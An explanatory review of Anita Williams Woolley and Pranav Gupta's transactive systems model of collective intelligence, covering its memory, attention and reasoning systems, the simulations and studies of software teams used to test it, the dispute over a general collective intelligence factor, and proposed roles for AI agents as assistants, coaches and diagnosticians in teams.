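# The transactive systems model of collective intelligence: Anita Williams Woolley and Pranav Gupta on memory, attention and reasoning in teams of people and AI

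## What is the transactive systems model, and how do its three systems work?

The transactive systems model of collective intelligence (TSM-CI) is a theory from organizational psychology that explains why some groups perform well across many kinds of task and keep doing so when conditions change. Anita Williams Woolley, a professor of organizational behavior at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it with Pranav Gupta, who was then a doctoral student there. In their account, members of a capable group know who knows what, who is busy with what, and what each of them wants from the work. Woolley and Gupta call the processes that produce and use this knowledge the transactive memory system, the transactive attention system and the transactive reasoning system. "Transactive" means that the processes run between people, so each member can draw on the minds of the others.

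Researchers use "collective intelligence" in more than one sense. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (2024), a review by other researchers, distinguishes collective intelligence from the wisdom of crowds, where someone averages the independent guesses of many people who don't have to meet. The transactive systems model concerns groups whose members work together and depend on one another.

### A factor in search of a cause

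Psychologists have known for more than a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the statistical factor behind this pattern general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues asked whether groups show the same pattern, which is the question the theory answers. They assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five and gave each group a varied set of tasks.

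In the first of their two experiments, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources, and then each group played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation between tasks of 0.28. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and the next factor for only 18%. A group's score on the first factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average of its members' individual intelligence scores, measured beforehand, correlated with that result at only 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

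The second experiment used 152 groups and replaced checkers with an architectural design task. The results were nearly the same, with the first factor accounting for 44% of the variance. More intelligent people did better among the 63 who did the design task alone, but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did. Across both experiments, individual intelligence still correlated weakly (0.15) with the group factor.

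A factor of this kind shows only that a group's scores rise and fall together. It would look much the same whether the cause was the members' talents, the way they talked to each other or something nobody had measured. The researchers asked, "If c exists, what causes it?", where c is their name for the factor. They found that groups scored higher when their members were better at reading mental states from pictures of eyes, and when speaking turns were more evenly spread. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women in the sample did better on the eye-reading test. These findings describe which groups score well, but not what their members do differently when a new problem arrives. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) note in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* that researchers still debate what the factor consists of.

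Gupta (2022), in his dissertation *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, starts from this gap: the field had a growing list of predictors and no detailed theory of the process. He also widens the definition. In the 2010 study, collective intelligence was a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. Gupta adds time, and writes the quantity as a sum:

Collective intelligence = sum, over a period, of (complexity of the task × the group's performance on it)

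Complexity here covers the workload, the uncertainty about rewards and about members' contributions, and the task's knowledge interdependence, which is how far it requires combining different people's skills. Suppose two teams each have an easy month with complexity 1 and a hard month with complexity 3. The first team scores 10 and then 2, and the second scores 6 both times. Both total 12 points, but weighting by complexity gives the first team 16 and the second 24. The measure therefore favors groups that keep performing well when complexity rises. A few hours in a laboratory can show how a group copes with variety, but hardly how it copes with a resignation or a doubled workload, so a high c score is at best partial evidence of collective intelligence in Gupta's sense.

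### Wegner's couples

Woolley and Gupta drew the model's mechanism from an idea from the 1980s. The psychologist Daniel Wegner had noticed that people in close relationships use each other as external memory. He called this transactive memory. For example, someone who doesn't know where the candles are can find them in a blackout by asking their partner.

Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, tested the idea on 59 dating couples. They kept some couples together and paired the other people with strangers of the opposite sex. Each pair studied 64 sentences containing items from seven areas, such as food, history and television, knowing that the experimenters would test them as a pair. Nobody could talk during the study period, so any advantage of the real couples had to come from what each partner already assumed about the other. Real couples agreed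 on which of them was the expert in 5.5 of the seven areas on average, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance.

When no one told them how to divide the task, real couples recalled 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers recalled 27.6. When the experimenters told other pairs who should remember which areas, the strangers recalled 30.1 items and the real couples only 23.8. Wegner and colleagues concede that the first difference is "not particularly robust". The second is stronger evidence that couples already divide the work of remembering, because an assigned scheme can disrupt that division only if it exists.

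In a later paper, Wegner compared group memory to a computer network and named three processes that make such a system work. People learn who knows what (directory updating), they assign new items to particular members (information allocation), and they plan how to find an item again based on who is likely to have it (retrieval coordination). The transactive systems model keeps all three, shortens their names to updating, allocation and retrieval, and applies them to attention and reasoning as well. The entries in the directory become metaknowledge, which is what a member knows about the skills, current work and goals of others and of themselves.

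*Transactive memory in small intimate groups* (2018), a review of research on couples and other small groups, identifies two problems that have never been fully resolved in Wegner's theory. Researchers must decide whether they are studying the person or the group, and they must show that the group's memory is more than its members' memories added together. The transactive systems model extends that theory, and both problems apply to each of its three systems.

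### The three systems

Gupta describes each system as having a capacity that is limited in each person, metaknowledge about how that capacity is distributed across the group, and the same three processes for updating and using that metaknowledge.

| | Memory | Attention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Knowledge and skill | Time and focus | Motivation and effort |
| Metaknowledge | Who knows what | Who is doing what | Who values what |
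| Work goes by | Skill | Priority and availability | Value to the group and its members |
| Visible sign | Specialization, credibility | Focus on priorities, convergence in time | Clear goals, commitment |
| Matters most when | Tasks combine many skills | Workload is high | Rewards and members' effort are uncertain |

An invented example helps distinguish the three systems. Six people run the payment page of an online shop. On a Friday afternoon, an hour after a software update, customers find they can no longer pay. Jonas wrote the payment code, Mara looks after the database, and Lin joined the team last month.

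#### Memory

People store new information under labels, use the labels to retrieve it, and gradually forget what they do not use. They also keep a rough index of what they remember, and its entries can refer to outside sources, such as an archive or a colleague. The transactive memory system develops from these references to outside sources.

Members fill in these directories through updating. Wegner and colleagues explain that people have little to go on with a stranger except stereotypes about age or sex. The directory improves when somebody agrees to take charge of a subject, when people reveal what they are good at, or when one of them has evidently seen some piece of information first or for the longest time. In a work team, members also infer skills from the tasks they see others complete. In allocation, members pass new information to the person who already knows most about related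 things, because that person will understand and retain it best. Repeated over months, this makes people specialists. In retrieval, someone calls on the specialist, and after enough good answers colleagues come to rely on that person's word. Researchers therefore recognize a functioning memory system when members have specialized and treat one another's expertise as credible.

If the payments team's memory system works well, the fault reaches Jonas within minutes, and Mara as soon as Jonas sees that the database is rejecting his requests. If the system is weak, the alarm goes to whoever is online, in this case Lin, who spends an hour reading the wrong logs. A less visible failure may have happened earlier in the week, when the bank announced a change to its security settings and each of the six team members assumed that someone else had noted it. Wegner and colleagues describe the same lapse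 in couples whose division of labour has become unclear.

#### Attention

Knowing that Mara is the right person is of limited use if she is busy with something else. Managers have traditionally handled this with fixed roles, workflows and routines. Gupta argues that these are no longer enough when people belong to several teams at once and move between them. In work with Woolley and Kathleen Carley, also of Carnegie Mellon, he introduces the transactive attention system to describe how members coordinate their focus themselves.

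Individuals filter what they attend to, partly by reflex and partly by choice, and group related tasks together because switching between unrelated ones takes time. They also monitor their own workload and decide what to take up next. In Gupta's account, team members also keep track of what their colleagues are working on and how urgent that work is compared with whatever has just come up.

To update this picture, members need to talk often or use a shared tool, such as a calendar or task tracker. Allocation means handing out new tasks or moving existing ones so that work does not pile up on one person while a more important job waits. One coordinator can do this for the whole group, or members can do it for themselves through a shared list of issues. Retrieval means getting several people's attention at the same time. A group can do this badly by calling everyone to a meeting that needed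 only two of them, or by letting people who must talk to each other miss each other all day.

When the system works, members concentrate their effort on the most important tasks. Their activity follows a pattern that researchers call burstiness, in which long quiet stretches alternate with short periods when members are active together and answer each other quickly. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, interpret this pattern as a sign that members have found routines for being available together when it matters, so they don't have to be available all the time.

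Suppose the payments team knows very well who has which skills but manages its attention poorly. Everyone knows that Mara must look at the database, but not that she has started a two-hour data migration and muted her messages. Meanwhile, two colleagues write the same apology to customers, and a third polishes a report that is due the following week. By the time Mara is available, Jonas has left to collect his children, and they can't have the conversation that would have settled the matter until evening.

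#### Reasoning

Gupta's account of the third system, reasoning, is mostly about goals and motives, though the name might suggest how groups weigh evidence and argue their way to a conclusion. Woolley explains the name in a podcast, *Collective Intelligence Compilation* (2025). She says a reasoning system has to identify the gap between the present state and a desired one and work out how to close it, which a group can hardly do until its members agree on what they want. Members who don't share the group's goals may decide that their time is better spent elsewhere.

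Each person has goals, some of them in conflict, and tasks that serve those goals. From time to time, people also consider whether to carry on, change their approach or give up. They use the same faculty to understand what their colleagues want, which depends on inferring what is in another person's mind. One of the clues from 2010 fits into the theory here, because the eye-reading test measures a skill of this kind.

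In the reasoning system, updating keeps members' view of one another's goals and motives accurate as circumstances change. Through allocation, the group decides which goals deserve its resources, and this determines what counts as urgent in the attention system. Retrieval is the group's success in obtaining time, skill and effort from current and prospective members. Clear goals and lasting commitment are the visible signs that the reasoning system is working.

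On that Friday, half of the payments team want to undo the update at once so that customers can pay. The others want to find the cause first, because undoing the update would also remove a feature promised to a large client. If nobody raises the disagreement, three people will undo the work of the other three. Over a longer period, the team also risks losing Mara. This is her fourth lost Friday evening in two months, she took the job to design systems rather than rescue them, and no one on the team has noticed. She does the work that night, but on Monday she starts answering recruiters. Gupta expects groups that routinely disregard members' needs to suffer disengagement, burnout and finally turnover.

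The model emphasizes commitment, but in the 2010 study, motivation, cohesion and satisfaction did not predict a group's score on the general factor. The two can be reconciled because Gupta's reasoning system is supposed to matter over longer periods and where members have other places to go. The groups in the study spent only a few hours together on tasks the experimenters had chosen, so members had little chance to drift away. Still, the 2010 data support this part of the theory less than its prominence might suggest.

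In Gupta's account, memory and attention serve efficiency by getting work done with the skills and hours available. Reasoning serves maintenance, which means choosing worthwhile goals and keeping the people needed to reach them. The systems also correct one another's excesses, which Gupta calls co-regulation. For example, if a team sends every problem to its best expert, that expert soon has a backlog, and the attention system then has to spread the tasks around.

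### From conference paper to review article

The model first appeared in a five-page conference paper, Gupta and Woolley (2021), *Articulating the role of artificial intelligence in collective intelligence*. The paper explained how people with limited mental capacity coordinate their resources and differing goals, and it already addressed combining human and AI systems. Gupta's dissertation followed a year later, with Woolley chairing the committee. It contains the full account of the three systems, a computer simulation and an analysis of open-source software teams. Gupta worked with Woolley and Carley on the theory chapter, and with Woolley on a chapter about detecting trouble in a group from its members' observable behaviour.

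The best-known statement of the theory is Woolley and Gupta (2024), *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, which was published online in 2023 and later in an issue of *Perspectives on Psychological Science* devoted largely to the psychology of collectives. Because Woolley is listed first, readers who meet the model through this article could easily underestimate Gupta's contribution. The article uses the demanding definition of collective intelligence, as the ability to solve a wide range of problems over time, under complex and changing conditions. Woolley and Gupta argue that the memory, attention and reasoning systems develop, adapt to one another and together produce and sustain that ability. They add that software teammates could watch for signs of trouble in how members collaborate, and perhaps step in.

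The article is mainly a review of research from several branches of psychology and earlier work on the model. The case for its central claim therefore depends on the earlier simulations and team studies.

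## Do simulations and studies of human teams support the model?

The most distinctive part of the model is co-regulation, in which the three systems regulate one another. Gupta notes that researchers had gathered plenty of evidence on individual constructs, such as transactive memory, but had rarely studied how these constructs work together.

Spreading work around relieves an overloaded expert such as Jonas. But if the payments team spreads it too widely, Lin ends up repairing code she doesn't understand, her repairs fail, and the team goes back to matching work with skill. In theory, the team settles on a balance between quality and speed that shifts with the workload. Even a well-balanced team that thinks only about getting work done may not notice that its goals have lost their value or that Mara is about to leave. The reasoning system has to detect such problems, which sometimes slows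 the work.

Gupta predicts that memory will matter most when tasks combine many people's skills, attention when the workload is heavy, and reasoning when rewards and members' effort are uncertain. These predictions are about differences between settings, so support for the attention prediction requires evidence that the advantage of teams with good attention systems grows with the workload, not just that these teams do better in general.

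### Six simulated members

Gupta first explored these ideas with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which simple simulated members follow rules and the researcher observes the group's behaviour. Each group has six members and runs for 240 time steps. Members either work on the tasks they receive or pass them to someone else. Their skills, rated from 1 to 10, improve slightly with use and fade after 30 steps without it. A member can keep up to three recently used skills in mind, and loses a step whenever a task requires any other skill. Members also keep a list of metaknowledge for each of the three systems, and Gupta can switch each list off.

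He first checked each system separately. Members stayed specialized when they could use the memory list and became less specialized when they could not. Similarly, the attention list kept members focused on high-priority tasks, and the reasoning list kept their effort up.

The first experiment compared groups that had no coordination, memory only, attention only, or both. Tasks required either three or all six of the available skills, and members received a new task every 30 steps or every 20. Each combination was run 20 times, for 320 runs in all. Groups earned points for finished tasks, but only half as many if they missed the deadline. Collective intelligence was measured by how fast a group earned points, which is simpler than Gupta's own definition because it does not weight performance by complexity.

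Groups with both systems did best in every environment. Memory-only and attention-only groups performed differently only when tasks required all six skills. Memory-only groups then did better under a light workload, and attention-only groups did better under a heavy one. When tasks required three skills and the workload was heavy, the two performed about equally, and groups with both systems did significantly better than either. Gupta considers this the most striking evidence for co-regulation. It fits his separate predictions less well, because a heavy workload alone gave attention-only groups no advantage over memory-only groups.

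In the first experiment, every member worked at full effort throughout. For the second, Gupta gave members needs for competence and for connection with others. Members whose satisfaction dropped below a threshold turned to tasks that served personal goals and worked at half effort. All 60 runs combined a heavy workload with tasks that required all six skills. Twenty groups had no coordination, twenty had the memory and attention systems, and twenty had all three systems. Groups with all three did best, and uncoordinated groups did worst.

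This result is unsurprising because the rules penalize a group twice for neglecting its members, and the simulated reasoning system is designed to spot neglect early. Gupta also did not vary how uncertain members' effort was. The experiment therefore shows that a reasoning system helps when effort can drop, but does not test his prediction that it helps more as uncertainty rises.

Simulations like these can show that a set of rules is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that real teams follow those rules or that no other rules would produce the same result. Gupta claims only that his rules are sufficient. He also derived his three predictions from the two experiments, so the experiments can't also test them.

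Unlike real colleagues, the simulated members always know one another's skills, because the whole group learns of every change without spending time or effort on communication. They also have no emotions, so nobody distrusts a colleague or resents being moved off an interesting task. Gupta lists these simplifications as limitations and expects the effort of keeping everyone fully informed to rise steeply with group size. The simulation probably overstates how well the three systems work, since people who misjudge their colleagues' skills would give work to the wrong person.

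### Software projects on GitHub

Gupta looked for evidence from real teams in Node.js, an open-source software system for which volunteers maintain many thousands of packages. They do most of this work on GitHub, a site that stores code and records who changed what and when. He selected 476 projects, out of about 400,000, that had at least three contributors a month between January 2018 and July 2019 and at least 1,000 downloads in the preceding year. He measured collective intelligence as the average of two scores that the Node.js community publishes for each project, one for the quality of its code and one for how well contributors maintain it.

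Workload was the number of open issues per member, where an issue is a reported bug or another task. To estimate knowledge interdependence, Gupta grouped files that people tended to change together into modules, and then calculated the average number of edits per module. He had no interviews or questionnaires, so he inferred the state of the three systems from traces of activity:

- **Memory:** the number of distinct groups of contributors divided by the number of modules. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that each module has its own specialists.
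- **Attention:** how many tags members attached to issues, which flag priorities or alert particular people, and how far activity came in bursts.
- **Reasoning:** how persistently contributors kept coming back from month to month.

He then ran two regressions, which estimate how the outcome changes with one measure while the others stay fixed. The first included workload, interdependence and four control variables (a project's popularity, size, age and number of contributors). Heavier workloads went with lower scores (a coefficient of -0.613), but interdependence made no detectable difference (-0.063). This regression explained 16.1% of the variance in scores. The second added the three systems and explained 24.5%. After adjustment for the number of variables, the figures were 15.0% and 22.4%.

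| System | Measure | Coefficient | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Tags per member | 0.694 | 0.606 with workload |
| Attention | Bursts of activity | 0.440 | 0.607 with workload |
| Memory | Specialization | 0.025 | 0.034 with interdependence |
| Reasoning | Persistence | 0.135 | None estimated |

The interaction column is the most important one for the predictions. A positive number there means a measure matters more as workload or interdependence rises. Everything in the table is statistically significant except the two memory results. The signs are safer to rely on than the exact sizes, because the intercept of the first regression is 0.153 when it should be zero if all the variables were standardized, as Gupta reports.

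#### Attention

The results supported the prediction about attention. Both measures were more strongly linked to project scores when the workload was heavy, and the busiest projects suffered most when they had little tagging or few bursts of activity.

However, the outcome is not fully independent of the predictors. The community's maintenance score depends partly on what share of issues remain open and for how long, and Gupta's workload measure also counts open issues. A project that falls behind on its issues will therefore tend to have a high workload and a low score. Tagging may help members clear the backlog, as the theory suggests, but energetic maintainers might also tag and close more issues whether or not the tags help anyone coordinate.

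#### Memory

Gupta argues that no memory effect appeared because interdependence was not a serious threat in these projects, so a memory system had nothing to protect them from. He adds that the projects already had well-developed memory systems, with an average specialization score of 0.80. He says he had predicted the lack of an effect.

If nearly all the projects handled interdependence well, its harm would not show up in the average. But interdependence should still harm projects with little specialization, and the interaction between the two tests this. The estimated interaction was 0.034 with a standard error of 0.086, which is compatible with no effect and with a modest effect in either direction. The projects had also not all reached the same high level of specialization, since their scores had a standard deviation of 0.30.

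The measures may be a better explanation. A single person can make hundreds of edits to a module, which would count as high interdependence without requiring anyone else's knowledge. The number of contributor groups divided by the number of modules is a rough measure of specialization, and it does not show whether members trust one another's expertise. The study neither supports the memory prediction nor gives a strong reason to reject it.

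#### Reasoning

Projects whose contributors kept coming back had somewhat higher scores, and Gupta counts this as support for his third prediction. He did not measure uncertainty because he assumed it was high in all the projects, since volunteers can leave whenever they like. But without differences in uncertainty, he could not test whether the reasoning system matters more as uncertainty rises. He could test only whether persistence goes with better scores, a result that would follow from many theories. Contributors may also stay because a project is going well.

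Gupta calls the study a "proof of concept" and acknowledges that it cannot establish the direction of cause and effect. Combining 18 months of activity into one set of figures also hides short crises, which is when co-regulation should be easiest to see. He writes that the data contain evidence of co-regulation, but neither regression includes an interaction between systems. The regressions test whether attention helps under a heavy workload, not whether a team's attention system corrects the mistakes of its memory system. The dissertation still appears to be the only full account of this study and the two simulation experiments.

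### One general factor, or three?

Other researchers have questioned whether groups that do well on one task are especially likely to do well on others, which is the pattern the model was meant to explain. Without that pattern, a theory of collective intelligence would have much less to explain.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also suspected that the correlations between tasks, though modest, were inflated for two reasons. Some groups seemed to have made little effort, which would lower all their scores together, and the data were nested, meaning that observations came in clusters with shared influences. They concluded that there was not enough evidence for collective intelligence as a construct.

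In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the critics had misread the correlations and that the data did not support their explanation based on effort and ability, but agreed that the measures needed improvement. Critics of the test treat low effort as an artifact, but in the transactive systems model, a group that cannot get effort from its members has a weak reasoning system. Effort could therefore reasonably be part of what the general factor measures, provided that a group's low effort reflects how its members work together. The critics' interpretation is better if people were simply bored by the experiment.

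A later and much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), pooled 22 studies, which covered 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. The results strongly supported the existence of a general factor. The way groups collaborated predicted their scores best, ahead of members' individual skill and group composition. This is encouraging for the transactive systems model, which is about group processes. Gupta and Woolley both worked on the analysis.

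Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that the average correlation between tasks in this analysis was 0.27 and the general factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost the same as in the 2010 study. But they point out that the analysis included only studies by the same research team, using the same set of online tests, and left out other published work, most of which had reached different conclusions. In their own study of 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted better than one. They interpreted these as acquired knowledge and the ability to solve new problems, both familiar components of individual intelligence. With only 29 groups, the study is weak evidence for any particular structure.

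*Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, presented by Graf, Gimpel and Barlow in 2019, is a more serious challenge because of its size. It pooled 13 studies of 745 teams, including some studies by Woolley and her collaborators. A single factor fitted the data badly, with a comparative fit index of 0.73 when they wanted a value above 0.90. They proposed three factors instead, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out tasks. But each factor depended almost entirely on one type of task, and no two types had a correlation above 0.17. It would be simpler to conclude that, in these data, success at one type of task predicted very little about success at another.

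Individual ability also remains a rival explanation. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, review independent studies of groups. In some, members' intelligence explained much of a group's score. In others, groups working through text chat showed no dominant factor. They also cite evidence that a single factor appears only on well-structured tasks, which have a clear route to one correct answer. But Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found a correlation of 0.26 between the general factor and performance on separate tasks across 857 groups. The factor seems to have some predictive value, though less than the correlation of 0.52 from the first experiment in 2010 might suggest.

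### What three factors could show

In a 2025 preprint, Kommol and colleagues connect this dispute to the model. They favour a hierarchical structure in which scores depend on three narrower factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, which in turn depend on a general one. They report that this structure fits better than plausible alternatives, especially in established groups whose members have had time to develop their collective cognition.

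If this is right, both sides of the dispute could be partly correct, since groups would have a general ability as well as more specific ones. But the preprint almost certainly uses the same data as the 2021 analysis. Both cover 22 studies, 5,279 people and 1,356 groups, and Riedl and Woolley worked on both. The preprint is therefore a new interpretation of earlier results rather than an independent replication, and the objection that the data come from one research team and one set of tests applies to it too.

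A good fit is also limited evidence for the general factor at the top of the hierarchy. It can support three narrower factors over one or two, but it can't distinguish a general ability from three abilities that happen to be correlated, because a general factor with three adjustable loadings can usually reproduce the three correlations exactly. For example, if the correlations between the narrower factors are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 reproduce them, since 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

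Even convincing evidence of three factors would not show that transactive processes produced them. Groups might do well on memory tasks because members know who remembers what, or because each member has a good memory. The reasoning factor poses a further problem because typical reasoning tests measure problem solving, whereas Gupta's reasoning system is mainly about goals and commitment, and a group can be good at one without being good at the other.

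The better fit in established groups is more suggestive, because people need time to learn about one another. But established groups may also differ from new ones in motivation or in how their members came to work together. An experiment that disrupted a group's metaknowledge, its members' knowledge of who knows what, would be more informative. Wegner and colleagues did something similar when they imposed a division of labour on couples, whose recall got worse. If disrupting metaknowledge lowered a group's memory scores much more than its attention and reasoning scores, the three factors would look much more like the three systems.

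### Bursts of activity and collective attention

The most direct evidence from observed behaviour is for attention. Gupta cites earlier studies in which working in bursts predicted innovation and collective intelligence. *Speaking out of turn*, a study of pairs, reports that video conferencing reduced collective intelligence and vocal synchrony, the coordination of people's voices as they talk.

Woolley, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence*, studied 584 people in 146 teams. They randomly assigned each team a stable hierarchy, an unstable one or none, and used patterns of speech to judge how well members coordinated their attention. Members of teams with a stable hierarchy synchronized their speech more, concentrating it in the same periods. Members of the other teams interrupted one another more. Higher collective intelligence was associated with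 synchronized speech in teams with a majority of women, but with interruptions in all-male teams.

The researchers randomly assigned hierarchy, which supports the conclusion that it changed how teams spoke. The evidence that speech in turn affected collective intelligence is weaker, because they did not assign speaking patterns. They also treat both synchrony and interruptions as possible signs of collective attention, so it is hard to say what speech would indicate a lack of it. The Node.js data are also a reason for caution about burstiness. On its own, burstiness had a correlation of only 0.06 with a project's score, and it was linked with performance only after Gupta accounted for workload and the other measures.

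## What roles does the model give AI agents in a team?

On the payments team's bad Friday, someone knew that Mara was busy, someone else knew that Lin was out of her depth, and the team was split over what to do, but nobody put these facts together. Gupta and Woolley argued in their 2021 paper that AI could help teams do this, and they used the three transactive systems to identify where.

Gupta bases the argument in his dissertation on a distinction between production technology, which helps people carry out a task, and coordination technology, which connects the efforts of different people. Ride-sharing software is coordination technology because it matches drivers with passengers. Woolley notes in *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups* that most work on AI has gone into production, although some people expect AI for coordination to do more for collective intelligence.

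### Assistant, coach and diagnostician

Assistive AI helps one person think, coach AI shapes how the group coordinates, and diagnostic AI monitors the group for trouble. Each role can serve each of the three systems:

| | Memory | Attention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | A search engine finds a fact its user has forgotten | A reminder brings up a task at the right time | A tracker of job postings or financial indicators informs its user's goals |
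| Coach | A tool alerts a member to a colleague's related work | Software splits up a project and coordinates the handovers | A bidding system identifies the plan most members support |
| Diagnostic | Software checks whether people work on what they are good at | Software looks for work spread over too many projects | Software tracks activity or mood for signs of fading commitment |

In the payments team, an assistive tool might help Jonas search his own logs. A coach might tell him that Mara is in the middle of a migration and find twenty minutes when both are free. A diagnostic agent might detect that this is Mara's fourth lost Friday and prompt the coach to raise it with the team. Gupta intends the roles to work together this way, with diagnosis triggering coaching.

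Several of the coaching tools he cites are older than the model, and he sorted them into its categories afterwards. They show that the categories can be used to classify tools, but not that the theory helps people build better ones. Woolley describes a more ambitious agent that would infer members' skills, suggest roles, move work away from overloaded people and detect frustration. It would also change its approach when it detected that people were annoyed with it or ignoring it.

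Gupta can imagine software that manages all of a group's interactions, but he doubts it would work as well in practice as in theory. Workers often override algorithms, even when doing so hurts them. People also lose motivation when they can't exercise judgement or feel responsible for the result, and they may stop keeping track of one another. In the model's terms, an agent that assigned every task perfectly could improve the group's use of skill and time but damage its reasoning system.

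### Three signs of trouble

A team's collective intelligence shows in its results, but by the time they decline, the cause may be hard to find. Gupta gives several reasons why noticing a problem late is harmful. A group can absorb a growing workload with little visible effect, then fail suddenly. Managers who learn of a problem late tend to overcorrect. Early success also creates habits, so a team that did well by sending every problem to its expert may keep doing so after its workload has doubled. A diagnostic agent therefore needs measures that change before the results do.

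Gupta takes three such measures from the psychologist Richard Hackman, who argued that effective teams put in enough effort, choose suitable ways of working, and apply their knowledge and skill well. In the transactive systems model, these become process indicators, which an observer can measure and use to infer the state of the three systems. Each indicator can go wrong in two ways:

| Indicator | What the observer sees | Likely source |
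|---|---|---|
| Effort | It keeps falling or fluctuating | Reasoning: the group is not winning its members' commitment |
| Effort | It is steady but low | Updating in all three systems: keeping one another informed takes too much time |
| Work strategy | The group keeps choosing unsuitable goals | Reasoning: the group sets its priorities badly |
| Work strategy | The group carries out its plans less well | Attention: work piles up, or people can't reach each other |
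| Use of skill | The group's relevant knowledge declines | Memory: new information is not reaching the people who could learn it |
| Use of skill | The wrong people do the work | Memory: the group is not calling on its experts |

To try the indicators out, Gupta added them to his agent-based simulation and gave each a score between 0 and 1:

Effort = units of work done in a time step ÷ 500

Work strategy = exp(−(s ÷ k)⁴), where s is the standard deviation of the number of tasks in members' inboxes

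Use of skill = the share of working time in which members have the level of skill their task requires

Six fully motivated members can produce 600 units, so a benchmark of 500 leaves some slack. The constant k sets how sensitive the score is to imbalance between inboxes. Because of the fourth power, small imbalances barely lower the score, but large ones lower it a great deal. Gupta multiplies the three scores to get a combined indicator of collective intelligence.

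Suppose the payments team produces 420 units in a time step, so its effort score is 420 ÷ 500 = 0.84. Mara has eight tasks in her inbox and the other five members have two each, so the standard deviation is 2.24. If k is 4, the strategy score is exp(−(2.24 ÷ 4)⁴), or about 0.91. Members have the skill they need for three quarters of their working time, so the skill score is 0.75. The product of the three scores is about 0.57.

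Gupta suggests investigating when an indicator is falling or is at or below a reference line of 0.75. Here only the skill score has reached that line, which suggests a problem in the memory system. A coach agent might discover that Lin is repairing the database and suggest giving the job to Mara. But Mara would then have nine tasks and Lin one, and the strategy score would drop to 0.81. The combined score would improve only if the change raised the skill score above about 0.84. Gupta proposes that interventions aim to raise the product of the indicators, because trying to maximize one can lower another.

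The diagnosis also depends heavily on k, which users set according to how much bottlenecking they will accept. If k is 2, the same inboxes produce a strategy score of 0.21 and a combined score of 0.13, and the agent would report a severe bottleneck. The formula also doesn't account for what the tasks are. Mara's eight tasks give the same score whether they are all trivial or one of them is stopping customers from paying. A team with forty tasks in every inbox scores a perfect 1.

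### Switching off one system at a time

The third simulation in Gupta's dissertation tested how the indicators change when a system is missing. He kept the demanding conditions of the second experiment, in which members' effort could drop. Of the 80 runs, 20 used groups with all three systems, and the rest were three sets of 20, each missing one system.

| Missing system | Effort | Work strategy | Use of skill | Performance |
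|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Steady at about 0.6 | Slowly declining | High | Lower but steady |
| Attention | Steady, below 0.75 | Declining | High | Lower and declining |
| Memory | Sharply reduced | High | Reduced | Lowest |

Groups with all three systems performed best. Effort fell when any one system was missing, so an agent that watched only effort could not have identified which one. An agent that also watched use of skill and inbox balance could have learned more, because use of skill dropped only in groups without a memory system, and those groups kept their inboxes balanced.

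The drop in effort without a memory system surprised Gupta. He explains it as a vicious circle in which members with the wrong skills took longer over their tasks, lost motivation, and then worked even more slowly. The simulation did not let members abandon a task they had started, and he expects a milder effect in teams whose members can.

The combined indicator followed much the same pattern as performance across the four kinds of group. Gupta concludes that it can serve as a leading indicator, one that changes before performance does. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because a similar pattern across groups doesn't show that the indicator changes first. Some agreement was also inevitable, since groups in the simulation earn points by working hard, using the right skills and avoiding bottlenecks, which is what the indicators measure.

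Gupta also knew which system he had switched off when he interpreted the results. A stricter test would give an observer only the indicators and ask which system was missing, preferably with some systems weakened instead of removed. This would be even harder with real teams. Gupta thinks the biggest practical problem is finding measures that accurately capture effort, strategy and skill in a particular workplace. To calculate the skill score, for instance, someone has to know how much skill each task demands and how much each person has.

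### People and machines as members of one group

In these examples, the agent mostly observes or advises a team of people. Gupta and colleagues went further in 2023 and proposed a research field, collective human-machine intelligence, that would study people and AI agents as parts of a single system. Computer scientists had long designed "cognitive architectures", which specify how one artificial mind perceives, remembers and decides. The researchers wanted equivalent designs for groups, and offered the transactive systems model as one. They named four problems that any such design has to solve:

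1. How do members perceive one another's goals, beliefs and preferences?
2. How do they align these as they change, and agree on joint priorities?
3. How do they perceive one another's knowledge, skills and capacity?
4. How do they develop shared norms for using these resources together?

In the model, a team uses its reasoning system to deal with the problems about goals, and its memory and attention systems to deal with the problems about knowledge and capacity.

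In a transactive system, both people and agents need metaknowledge. Jonas should know what an agent does well and where it fails before he gives it part of the payment code. To decide whether to interrupt Mara, the agent needs some model of what she is doing and how urgent she thinks it is. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe and want "theory of mind". Gupta and colleagues found that researchers had mostly studied how machines predict other machines and how people understand machines, and had paid less attention to how machines might model real people.

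Woolley and Gupta suggest building agents with instance-based learning, an approach that their co-author Cleotilde Gonzalez helped develop. Such an agent stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. It estimates the value of an action by averaging past results, each weighted by the probability that the agent will retrieve it from memory. Suppose an agent has asked Mara for help on two Fridays. The first time she answered at once, which was worth 10 points, and the second time she didn't answer, which was worth 0. If the retrieval probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, the estimated value of asking her again is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3.

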